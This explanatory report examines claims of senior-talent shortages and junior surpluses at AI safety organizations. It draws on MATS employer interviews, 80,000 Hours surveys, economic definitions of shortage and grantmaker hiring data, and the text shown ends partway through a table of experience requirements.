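# Senior and junior talent gaps at AI safety organizations: what surveys and hiring data show

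## What counts as a senior talent gap and who reports one

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, company teams, government institutes and academic groups that work to reduce severe risks from AI. Such an organization has a talent gap when it cannot hire the people it wants for a kind of role. A senior talent gap is one near the top of the career ladder, among people who direct research, manage staff, run operations or build complex software without much help.

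People usually say that AI safety organizations get far more junior applicants than they can take but struggle to fill senior jobs because too few candidates can do them. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety research, reported both problems after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Its report suggests that the two are linked because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organizations with too few mentors therefore hire only people who need little supervision, and promising juniors don't get hired.

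A shortage of senior talent and a surplus of junior talent can occur separately. If AI safety became fashionable among students while budgets stayed flat, hundreds of graduates could compete for a handful of places even though every team already had a lead and no senior job was open. In a new specialty that few students have heard of and almost nobody has practiced for ten years, employers would struggle to find both leads and beginners. Employers may also fail to recognize suitable people at both levels, so that jobs stay open despite many applications for reasons that have little to do with scarcity.

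Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, treated engineers and scientists as a set of linked markets, one for each specialty and grade of ability. The shortage in each market *i* is *X*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ, the number of workers employers demand minus the number available, and a negative value is a surplus. Arrow assumed that the grades are substitutes, so when one becomes expensive, employers turn to another. If all the markets start in balance and demand then grows at least as fast as supply in each, none of them falls into surplus. A senior shortage alongside a junior surplus therefore requires at least one of these assumptions to fail. The supply of juniors might be growing faster than the demand for them. Or seniors and juniors might be complements, as the MATS mechanism implies, so that each missing research lead removes several junior jobs.

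### The employers and their career ladders

Small nonprofits make up much of the field. Some do technical research, some study policy, and others run courses and fellowships. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, many are small enough that a senior hire may have to take on administrative tasks, though some plan to grow fast. The guide mentions one that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

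Frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models, employ their own safety teams. MATS Research distinguishes between researchers on these teams, who test new safety methods, and implementation engineers, who build those methods into products without degrading the products' other abilities. Implementation requires senior software engineering skill, and the companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for it. Government institutes hire under public-sector rules, which can include requirements for citizenship or security clearance. Funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy hire grantmakers, and their grants help determine how many jobs the nonprofits can offer.

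The usual research career path begins with a fellowship, a mentored program that typically lasts some months. A junior researcher or engineer then works on projects that someone else has designed. A more experienced researcher designs projects, a research lead sets a direction and is responsible for a team's results, and a research director does the same for several teams or a whole organization. In a separate role, research managers plan, support and oversee other people's research without necessarily choosing its direction. 80,000 Hours notes that they need some knowledge of the research, but in less depth than the researchers.

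Generalists, the field's word for people in operations, program management, organization-building and similar work, have a parallel career ladder. It runs from assistants and coordinators to program managers, who design and run events or fellowships, and then to directors of operations and chief operating officers. A chief operating officer helps set strategy and builds the systems for hiring, pay and management. Chiefs of staff are harder to place on this ladder because some sit in on most of an executive's meetings and manage the executive's inbox, while others run a hiring round or manage employees.

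### Three meanings of "senior"

"Senior" can refer to a job title, to years of experience, or to the ability to lead work without supervision. These often go together in older professions, but in AI safety someone can easily have one without the others.

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast in July 2025, he was 26, had no graduate degree, and had spent about four years in the specialty. He had joined the company expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile page for fellowship applicants, gives his title as Senior Research Scientist and the number of people he has mentored at MATS as about 50. He is senior by title and ability to lead, though his years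 of work would make him junior in most professions. Nanda's explanation is that anyone who enters a small, fast-growing field early can soon be among its most experienced people, for reasons only loosely related to talent.

A contrasting case is an imaginary manager who has spent 20 years in industry, taken a company from 30 employees to 100, and never read anything about AI risk. The industry experience matches 80,000 Hours' description of a top candidate for running a growing organization. The manager is senior by years and previous title, but whether this person can lead without supervision depends on the job. Building a payroll or IT system requires little knowledge of AI safety, while choosing which donors to approach or how much public controversy to risk requires a good deal, because those choices depend on what the organization believes about AI and how soon it expects trouble.

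Hiring managers call the missing knowledge "context", meaning familiarity with the field's arguments, organizations and priorities. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* lists lack of context as the least obvious reason employers reject people early who otherwise have the right skills. According to 80,000 Hours, employers care about context because senior staff make judgment calls that depend on the organization's aims, small teams want colleagues who share the mission, and busy staff hesitate to spend time on training. Organizations differ in how much context they require. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, whereas the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, has less of a shared view.

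The sources on hiring use "senior" differently. MATS Research mostly uses the third meaning, since its interviewees want people who can set a research agenda and work autonomously. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), AIS Hiring Snapshot's count of open jobs, goes by titles such as "Director", "Principal", "Head of" and "Chief of Staff". It would count a young chief of staff who mainly handles an executive's inbox as senior. So a shortage of people who can lead research and a large number of advertisements with senior titles may describe different jobs, and adding them together would be a mistake.

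### Vacancies, shortages and surpluses

An employer can want to hire without having a vacancy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job as open only if a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. By this definition, a director who would "always make room" for a brilliant research lead has no vacancy, and neither does a company team that could take on more people but lacks permission to add staff. Recruiting through personal contacts can count, because the job doesn't have to be advertised publicly.

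A vacancy can also disappear while the employer still lacks the skills it needs. The Scottish Government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024* distinguishes a skill-shortage vacancy, for which an employer cannot find applicants with the required skills, qualifications or experience, from a skills gap, in which a current employee lacks the skills to do the job fully. If a nonprofit gives up looking for an operations director and promotes a researcher who has never managed anyone, the skill-shortage vacancy may become a skills gap, even though the number of open jobs falls.

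In economics, a shortage exists at a particular rate of pay. Arrow defines it as firms being willing to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, note that the term has no universally agreed definition, and they add that the imbalance must be sustained and must exist at the prevailing wage and working conditions. The official Australian definition, in Jobs and Skills Australia's *Occupation Shortage Report* (2024), also requires a reasonably accessible location, which matters for employers who insist on work in one expensive city. A nonprofit that finds nobody at $120,000 but could choose among five people at $250,000 has a shortage at the pay it offers. It may equally well have a budget problem, so pay is a separate test of a claimed shortage.

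Higher pay may not end a shortage quickly. For a single market, Arrow's equations imply that the shortage settles at *e* / [*k*(*a* + *b*)], where *e* is the yearly growth in demand, *k* is how fast pay rises for each missing worker, and *a* + *b* is the number of places by which a unit of extra pay narrows the gap, partly by attracting workers and partly by discouraging employers from hiring. In an invented example, demand grows by 10 research leads a year, employers raise pay by $500 a year for each lead they lack, and every $1,000 of extra pay narrows the gap by one person. The shortage then levels off at 20 leads, and pay rises by $10,000 every year without closing it. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) applied this kind of reasoning to the American market for engineers and scientists.

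All these definitions concern what employers will pay for. They don't cover how many research leads AI safety needs to succeed, which could be many more than any employer has money to hire.

There is a surplus of applicants when more people apply than there are jobs, and a surplus of employable applicants when more people could do the work, at the pay offered and with the supervision available, than there are jobs. The supervision condition matters most for juniors. A graduate who would do good work under a mentor may be employable at one organization but not at another that has no mentor to spare.

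The two surpluses can differ widely in ordinary labor markets. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Occupation Shortage Report* (2026) draws on a telephone survey of employers who had recently advertised jobs. In the year to December 2025, they received an average of 22.9 applicants per vacancy and judged 9.2 of them qualified and 4.9 suitable, but filled only 70.7 percent of the vacancies. Jobs can stay unfilled despite that average because some vacancies may attract nobody suitable, and because one candidate may be suitable for several jobs but can take only one.

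Whether a qualified applicant counts as suitable also depends partly on how selective the employer is. Jobs and Skills Australia defines the "suitability gap" as the share of qualified applicants whom employers reject as unsuitable, and found it wider in occupations that ask for more experience. The gap was 78 percent for engineering managers, from whom employers wanted an average of 7.1 years of experience, compared with 61 percent across all occupations. But the gap also widens when jobs are easier to fill, probably because employers can be choosier. A hiring manager who likes only two applicants out of a hundred might therefore be choosing from a strong pool rather than facing a shortage.

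The acceptance rate for applications can understate a candidate's chance of getting a job, because one person may apply for several. If 100 candidates each apply for the same 10 jobs, employers receive 1,000 applications and make 10 hires. The acceptance rate is 1 percent, but one candidate in ten gets a job.

### Four kinds of evidence

The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautioned in *It takes more information to understand labor shortages* (1999) that no single measure of occupational shortages exists and that analysts have to combine several kinds of data. For AI safety, there are four main kinds of data.

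| Kind of source | What it observes | What it cannot see | Usual sense of "senior" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer surveys and interviews | Which roles employers want and which they find hard to fill, including jobs they never advertise | Whether the people they rejected would have done well; whether they would pay more | Ability to lead, or a type of job |
| Application records | Numbers of applications, places and offers | How many distinct people applied; how many rejected applicants were employable | Level of the program or job |
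| Job advertisements | Titles, stated requirements and sometimes pay | Unadvertised jobs; who applied; whether anyone was hired | Title or required years |
| Recruiter and candidate reports | How selection works in practice, stage by stage | How common each experience is; people who never tried or gave up early | Years of experience |

Some of the evidence comes from organizations with a stake in what people believe about the market. 80,000 Hours, which published *Survey results* (2025), advises people on entering the field, and MATS Research trains the juniors whose prospects it describes. Both know the employers well. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with seven organization leaders and talent practitioners. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, which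 probably favored people who had found the process frustrating.

Job advertisements avoid that problem, since nobody has to volunteer an opinion. AIS Hiring Snapshot collected 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight organizations on June 17, 2026, but warns that much senior hiring never appears in public. When a nonprofit finds its research director through a referral, there may be no advertisement or applications to count, and only the people involved know how long the search took. A fellowship with an open application form, by contrast, produces a count of applicants. There are therefore fairly good numbers for the junior half of the claim, while evidence for the senior half depends much more on what employers and recruiters choose to report.

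## Interviews with research employers by MATS in 2024 and 2025

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety research and helps them find work in the field. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, under a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood Research. They receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and computing, and more than 80 percent of those who apply for a 6-to-12-month extension get one. In its call for applications for winter 2027, MATS reported that it had 631 alumni and that 75 percent of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security.

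MATS has interviewed employers twice, in early 2024 and late 2025. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told Haimes, the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that people often ask MATS whom to hire, and that it recommends fellows who did well in the program.

### Who took part and how MATS combined the answers

For the earlier study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours each in the winter and spring of 2024. They started from a claim they had often heard, that a lack of research leadership is the main thing holding AI safety back.

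Kidd, who managed the project, described how MATS chose the interviewees in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS looked for every AI safety organization that was hiring and approached the most senior person it could get there whose work related to safety. That leaves out job applicants, as well as organizations that had no money for new staff or had given up on a search. The published list of interviewees is broader than Kidd's account, with social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts as well as research and organization leaders, so some of the 31 probably weren't describing jobs they had to fill themselves.

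The team condensed its interview notes into what it called a distilled consensus, and attributed no view to any person or organization because it had promised anonymity. Anonymity may let a research director talk more freely about a failed search or a weak team. But readers cannot tell how many interviews lie behind each conclusion, whether several interviewees worked for the same company, or how much they disagreed. The published ranking would look the same whether nine out of ten company researchers preferred one kind of hire or only six out of ten did. The analysis leaves out governance organizations because yams and colleagues weren't confident that they had enough data on them.

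For the later study, John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, analyzed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, and included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. Interviewees were typically team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the findings on governance are based on fewer interviews. Teichman describes the result as a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", names no interviewees, and almost never indicates how many of them held each view. MATS doesn't state how many people or organizations took part in both studies, so a difference between the two could come from a change of interviewees as easily as from a change in the market.

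### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 study sorted people in AI safety research into three types, according to the work they do best.

An Iterator is a strong experimenter who runs many experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next. Iterators usually work within an existing research direction. yams and colleagues gave Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, as their central example and also listed Neel Nanda. Kidd objected when Haimes passed on a friend's comparison of Iterators to paralegals. In Kidd's view, an Iterator is much more than an engineer carrying out assigned tasks. Iterators, as Kidd sees them, form and test original hypotheses and have good research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

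A Connector links theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments, which opens up new research directions. The study's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Connectors take a long time to become useful because they have to absorb many competing theories and test their own in debate with other experts, who are busy. They are also hard to spot in advance. Most interviewees who discussed the problem thought the reliable way to identify them was through a series of conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks.

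Amplifiers know enough about the research to follow it, but they are best at managing people, running projects and communicating. In the interview with Haimes, Kidd compared them to technical program managers at software companies, who rarely write code at work but need to understand how it gets written. Amplifiers include research managers and some of the more technical generalists.

These types describe kinds of work, and people of each type can be junior or senior. Nanda, for example, is an Iterator and a research lead, while a graduate with a bold new theory of AI risk and no track record is an inexperienced Connector. An employer asking for Iterators may therefore want beginners or people with years of practice, and the 2024 interviewees differed on this. Those at frontier companies were most excited about experienced Iterators who could design and carry out a series of experiments on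 their own. Small organizations wanted some experience, though not necessarily much.

### Needs by size of organization in 2024

yams and colleagues published a ranking of needs for four kinds of employer or research setting. The reasons in the last column come from their discussion of it.

| Setting, early 2024 | Greatest need | Next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
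| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | Founders already supply the ideas and the people skills, and money is short |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growing teams need people and project managers |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on existing research directions |

Only organizations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first. Founders of organizations with fewer than 10 staff could usually manage everybody themselves, but at around 20 staff, organizations strongly needed people who could take over managing staff, projects and research. So if a dozen small nonprofits all grew from 8 people to 20 in the same year, they would report a new shortage of managers even if the number of capable managers had not changed.

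This pattern also shaped how MATS judged the claim it had set out to check, that research leadership was the main constraint. Early in the project, MATS found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate." It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight into research strategy. Several interviewees at growing organizations said that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Because existing leaders could supply the vision, these employers looked for senior candidates with people skills and some familiarity with AI safety, a profile closer to a research manager than a research lead.

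A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the top row of the ranking in a comment under the study. The team considered managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It had struggled to fill the role because it wanted one person with research or engineering experience, management skill and enthusiasm for its particular research agenda. A co-author replied that the two accounts were compatible, because the ranking reflected how many people employers wanted. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

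The author estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 additional Iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, which makes a manager worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary hires if the team couldn't otherwise have grown. An employer who asks for 50 Iterators and 10 Amplifiers may therefore still gain more from the next Amplifier than from the next Iterator. A ranking by headcount tends to put senior roles low because organizations need fewer of them. People who call senior talent a bottleneck usually mean that a missing senior person does the most damage, which a headcount ranking doesn't measure.

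According to yams and colleagues, people with the skills of Amplifiers are plentiful in the general workforce, and AI safety organizations often hire them successfully even when they have had little exposure to the field. Yet they also concluded that too few people were arriving from other professions, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet demand. These findings can both be true if suitable managers don't hear about the jobs or if employers reject them. Kidd later gave The Cognitive Revolution a different explanation, that employers want great people managers who also have research experience, which he compared to hitting two bullseyes. Employers that demand more research experience can hire fewer of the managers in the general workforce.

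The study reported weak demand for Connectors. Most small organizations had formed around one founder's ideas and wanted people to carry them out, although most would have made an exception for a researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. MATS compared this lack of interest with the apparently high number of aspiring Connectors applying to its own and similar programs, and inferred that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. No interviewee is on record as saying this. The inference suggests a surplus of one kind of junior candidate while employers were asking for more Iterators, including some who were fairly new.

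The bottom row of the table is about grants that funders of independent researchers would like to make, not about jobs. These funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions. MATS inferred from this that they would favor Iterators.

Some readers objected that such a study could not show what AI safety needs. The LessWrong copy was originally titled *Talent needs in technical AI safety*. Kidd replied in the comments there that "talent needs" meant existing job and funding opportunities as current funders and leaders saw them, and that the study made no claim about which jobs ought to exist. MATS then changed the title to refer to the needs of safety teams. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives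 it wants. One author agreed that they had deliberately written little about the people needed to found new organizations. Employers' weak demand for Connectors in 2024 is therefore compatible with a shortage of founders.

### How a lack of supervisors limits junior hiring

The 2025 study has no ranking by size. Its main finding is that the shortage of senior people leaves organizations with too few mentors, so they reject promising juniors. According to MATS, more funding doesn't remove the limit on mentoring, and an organization that grows too fast can overwhelm its supervisors. Organizations short of mentors typically hire experienced researchers instead, who can set a research agenda, work autonomously and contribute right away.

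A bad hire would use up supervision that employers cannot spare, so they look for strong evidence that a candidate can work independently. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

A hypothetical organization with four researchers who can each mentor three juniors has room for 12 juniors, whether 100 people apply or 1,000. A larger grant adds places only if it pays for another mentor, and if one of the four leaves, three junior places are lost. Hiring only independent researchers makes the senior shortage worse, because employers who cannot train juniors compete for the researchers who could have trained them. It may also prolong the shortage, since juniors who never get a first job don't become supervisors.

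It is unclear how many people one manager can supervise. The 2024 estimate was that each manager allows an organization to hire 5 to 10 Iterators, but Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others and that one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Managing people is less work than teaching them to do research, so a company that hires experienced people can give each manager a larger team than a nonprofit that takes on beginners can.

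Kidd's account of the hiring decision also differs slightly from the 2025 report's. He said a fast-growing organization considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether the candidate could soon manage others too. Hiring managers had told MATS that they had the money and a clear need but that applicants didn't meet their standards. On this account, employers judge candidates for fairly junior jobs partly on their potential as research leads, and may turn down a competent researcher who could easily do the immediate work but will always need a supervisor.

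Employers value fellowships so much because they rely on trusted references. A mentor who has watched a fellow work for months can describe the person's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, in the words of one complaint in the report, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organizations said even three months can be too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used purely for hiring, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, though fellows would produce less research.

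These complaints are as much about the difficulty of recognizing independent researchers as about how few there are. Employers who need months of observation to identify an independent researcher will overlook some who have already applied, especially people who have never worked with anyone the employer knows. An experienced scientist from another field could be fully capable of leading a project but lack the only kind of evidence these employers accept. The interviews cannot show how many such people there are, because MATS spoke to employers rather than applicants.

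Teichman doesn't say which steps in the chain came from interviewees and which came from MATS. The preference for trusted references and the complaints about academic ones seem to come directly from employers. MATS itself makes the causal claim that a lack of supervisors forces organizations to be so selective. A large supply of applicants could also explain the selectivity, since employers with hundreds of strong applicants can be choosy whether or not they have supervisors to spare. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to check whether, among organizations with similar applicants and budgets, those with more available mentors hire more juniors. Neither MATS study did.

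MATS reports an exception to the mechanism. Some larger, well-established organizations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring. Another research lead would create no junior jobs there until someone approved the positions, and a count of vacancies would miss the hires these organizations wanted to make. The report doesn't identify or count the organizations. If they include the frontier companies, which run some of the field's largest teams, the exception could affect a large share of safety jobs.

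The report's two descriptions of current demand are also in tension. Its account of the bottleneck says employers seek people who can set research agendas, but a later passage reports a strong preference for Iterators who can quickly carry out experiments on established ones. Kidd told Haimes that the people running research labs say they have more than enough ideas and need people to execute them. Employers probably want people who can work independently within an existing agenda, which is a lower standard than the ability to create a new one. MATS adds that, for the field as a whole, training people who set agendas may be more valuable than training more people to work on existing ones. This is MATS's own judgment and goes beyond what employers were asking for.

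In governance, interviewees instead said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, what regulators can do and how Congress differs from the executive branch. Employers wanted policy knowledge combined with direct experience in government, much of which people can get only on the job. They also valued the ability to work with opponents and accept partial wins. Someone with ten years in a congressional office might meet these requirements without any record in AI safety, so senior candidates for governance jobs may come from quite different careers than research leads. MATS conducted few governance interviews, so these findings are tentative and worth checking against other sources.

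### The forecast that AI will replace junior work

Interviewees in 2025 expected automation to change which people they needed. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving toward AI agents that build entire software features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. The senior engineers noticed poor design in AI-written code and corrected the agent, while juniors often accepted the output and produced tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite.

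MATS inferred from these reports that automation may raise the standard people have to meet, because design judgment and the ability to check an AI's work become more valuable as writing code takes less effort. The organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical execution within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). They expected more demand for research taste, strategic judgment, working with people and the ability to direct AI systems. If they are right, the junior surplus could grow even if no more people apply, because employers would stop offering the tasks that beginners have used to prove themselves.

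Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. An Iterator's advantage is running many experiments quickly, and AI agents are taking over much of that work. When experiments take less effort, a team can test a new research direction soon after someone thinks of it, so good directions become scarcer than the capacity to test them. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs had not consistently agreed.

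Kidd made a different forecast in January 2026, which he presented as his own prediction about AI progress. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers were not yet the type most in demand across the whole field but would probably become so within a year or two, because AI lowers the technical skill people need to contribute and leaves management as the constraint. He also saw an advantage for young people, who have often used the newest tools constantly. This conflicts with the finding that senior engineers use them better. Routine experimental work loses value in both forecasts, but they differ on which senior role will be hardest to fill, and a training program would have to prepare people very differently for each role.

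In a comment on the 2025 report, a reader asked whether anyone had assessed how well the 2024 findings had held up, and worried that people might train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never materialized. Teichman (jteichma) replied that MATS had not expressly assessed this. Teichman's impression was that the three types were still sound but the emphasis was shifting. Teichman added that companies that still wanted Iterators admitted AI would largely replace those skills within a few years, and that some companies were looking for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste.

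Teichman concluded that such predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change" and proposed looking again in two years. A proper check would follow the employers interviewed in 2024 and record whether the organizations with 10 to 30 staff hired the managers they had asked for, how long that took, and whether they hired more juniors afterward. The last of these would also test the supervision mechanism, under which junior hiring should rise once the new managers are in place.

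## Surveys on management, operations and other lead roles

MATS mostly interviewed people who hire researchers. The main evidence on managers, operations staff, policy specialists and grantmakers comes from an 80,000 Hours survey of leaders, some smaller sets of interviews, and the public statements of one large employer, Coefficient Giving.

### The profiles employers find hardest to hire

In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organizations working to make advanced AI go well. They asked what sort of people the organizations would hire in the coming years, how people could prepare for a job, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. Barnes (2025) summarized the answers for job hunters in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. The title calls the respondents hiring managers, while the text describes them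 as heads of organizations. In a nonprofit of ten people, one person may be both, but the head of a larger organization may know little about the applicants a team lead turned down.

Employers had trouble finding people who would make great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. Of these, only chief of staff is a job, and Barnes says it requires organization-building skills. Language and citizenship have little to do with seniority, and a European citizen in their early twenties who had taken a course on AI risk could fit the last description.

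The answers about experience also fit poorly with a senior shortage. Several respondents said that, except in technical research, a short course or fellowship could teach enough about AI safety to someone who was talented or had spent one to three years building a relevant skill. For policy jobs, 80,000 Hours reported that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty, and counted reading, building relationships and contributing to public consultations toward it. Policy experience was among the hardest things to find even though employers wanted only a little of it, which suggests that they lack people near the start of their careers.

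These results are hard to weigh because "several" of 38 could mean four people or fifteen. Barnes doesn't give the wording of the questions, how many leaders received them, or how many named each profile. The summary also contains no direct answer to the question about future hiring, which could have shown how many junior and senior people the organizations wanted.

*Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, says that organizations in two talent surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, reported struggling most to fill senior management and operations positions. It lists chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior program or people managers. It later says the same surveys identified these roles as the most important bottleneck to growth. These are different claims, because a job can be very hard to fill without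 holding back growth, as a post for a Mandarin-speaking analyst might be. Without the wording of the survey questions, it is unclear which claim the respondents supported.

The organization's "own" survey is probably the one from 2025. When 80,000 Hours reposted those results, it called them "our 2025 AI safety talent survey", which closely matches the review's description. But the review doesn't identify the survey, and chiefs of staff are the only role in both lists. The same 38 people may have answered one question about qualities, which the newsletter reported, and another about positions, which the review reported. Or 80,000 Hours may have run another survey later.

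The grantmaker is unidentified. Coefficient Giving is an obvious candidate because it is the largest funder of AI safety and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, but the surveys it has described publicly don't match. The review's surveys were about which jobs employers couldn't fill. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, reports on surveys from 2020 and 2023 that asked people what had influenced their careers. In 2023, a quarter of the 329 respondents listed a university group among their top four influences. Coefficient Giving may have run another survey privately, or the grantmaker may be a different funder.

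The review's text gives no question wording, number of respondents or percentages for either survey. The surveys' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some people may have answered both. A grantmaker would probably survey the organizations it funds, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) notes that most of the organizations on its job board are largely grant-funded.

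### Why management jobs stay open

These roles are hard to fill partly because fewer people want them. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people were interested in the job. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, 80,000 Hours' January 2026 account of a conversation with Kidd, he similarly explained that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage it. If so, a training program for research managers would help only if its graduates didn't then apply for research jobs.

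Kidd also said that research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. If so, the employers he had described to The Cognitive Revolution, who want research experience too, may be asking for more of it than the job requires.

Kidd's list of scarce people included executives who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more, founders, communicators, field-builders (people who bring others into the field and support them), and mid-career professionals who could oversee work done by AI. These are one person's impressions of the technical side of the field. 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders had told it much the same, but doesn't identify them. Kidd's views also draw on his work at MATS, so they don't independently confirm the MATS interviews.

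Senior generalists have a harder time than researchers proving their ability to employers, because a manager who talked a director out of a bad expansion plan has no equivalent of a paper to show. According to 80,000 Hours, recruiters want proof of good strategic decisions in AI safety, and people outside the field have few chances to make such decisions. The best candidates are also often well into their careers and have less time for the courses and conferences where they could become known.

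BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers had the most trouble finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. It describes such leads in engineering, research, communications and policy. The engineering lead, for example, makes good decisions about the design of complex systems, has built up a team, and can help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. The policy lead has worked directly with government and knows how to get a proposal to the right people.

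The sketches combine wishes from several organizations, so perhaps no single employer wanted everything in them. None describes a chief of staff or an operations director, probably because of the kinds of work the managers did. BlueDot Impact concludes that the biggest barrier for capable outsiders is lack of context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. It has an interest in that conclusion, although the leaders Barnes and Todd surveyed mentioned BlueDot's courses more than any other program.

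A small set of interviews from 2026 suggests that organizations experience the shortage of generalists very differently. Two professionals who were trying to enter the field as generalists approached about 20 organizations, mainly contacting people who led operations or organization-building. Their findings are based on seven interviews and one written response. Two interviews were with the same person, so the eight accounts came from at most seven people, mostly in governance and field-building.

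Several participants said that openly advertising generalist jobs had brought in few applications, or applicants who knew too little about the field. But one leader at a small, established research organization said that finding generalists was not a main problem there, because a referral had recently filled its operations job. Another participant, who matched candidates with employers, reported that about half of the roles matched in a year were close to operations. So employers hire many such people, but this share is weak evidence of how hard they are to find.

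Leaders' answers probably depend a good deal on timing. A nonprofit with one operations director may need a new one only every few years. If an interviewer calls while the job is open and nobody in the leader's network is available, the leader will describe a serious shortage. A month after a friend recommends someone suitable, the same leader may see no problem. A one-time survey includes some organizations in each situation, and a long list of "hardest roles" may partly reflect who happened to leave that year.

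80,000 Hours says many organizations have trained and promoted early-career staff because they struggle to find experienced professionals who understand their thinking. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders on questions such as how to budget if powerful AI arrives soon.

Promotion can also leave skills gaps that a count of vacancies would miss. In the 2026 interviews, one participant described operations run by people without an operations background, who needed extra training and whose work needed correction. Another described researchers who became managers out of duty and learned to lead people on the job, with help from courses and AI tools.

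### Grantmaking as a test case

Grantmakers decide which projects a funder should support. They assess proposals, advise the people they fund, and increasingly look for founders to start new projects. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker hiring is a useful test of the senior-gap claim because the organization has plenty of money for grants, recruits junior and senior people in the same rounds, and publishes what it wants from each. Its staff have also argued publicly about why it doesn't hire more.

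The grantmaking teams are small for the amounts they give out. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grantmakers and expected to make more than $130 million in grants that year, or over $43 million each, according to *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. Bergal writes that the 11 people on another team made up a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies a total of about 33 people.

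In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* advertised jobs across the organization's work on global catastrophic risks and described people, not funding, as its biggest constraint. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, wrote that the organization routinely hired fewer people per round than it had planned. It had also extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied. When an employer with money to spend fails to fill its jobs, that is better evidence of a shortage than a survey answer, though it shows a shortage only at the standard and pay the employer chose. These statements also come from appeals for applicants, whose writers have a reason to stress how badly they need people.

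The advertisement for the technical team sets out how much experience it typically expected at each grade.

| Grade | With AI safety experience alone | With experience from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | Roughly 0.5 to 2 years | No separate route stated |
| Associate Program Officer | 2 to 4 years | 0.5 to 2 years in AI safety, plus 3 or more elsewhere |
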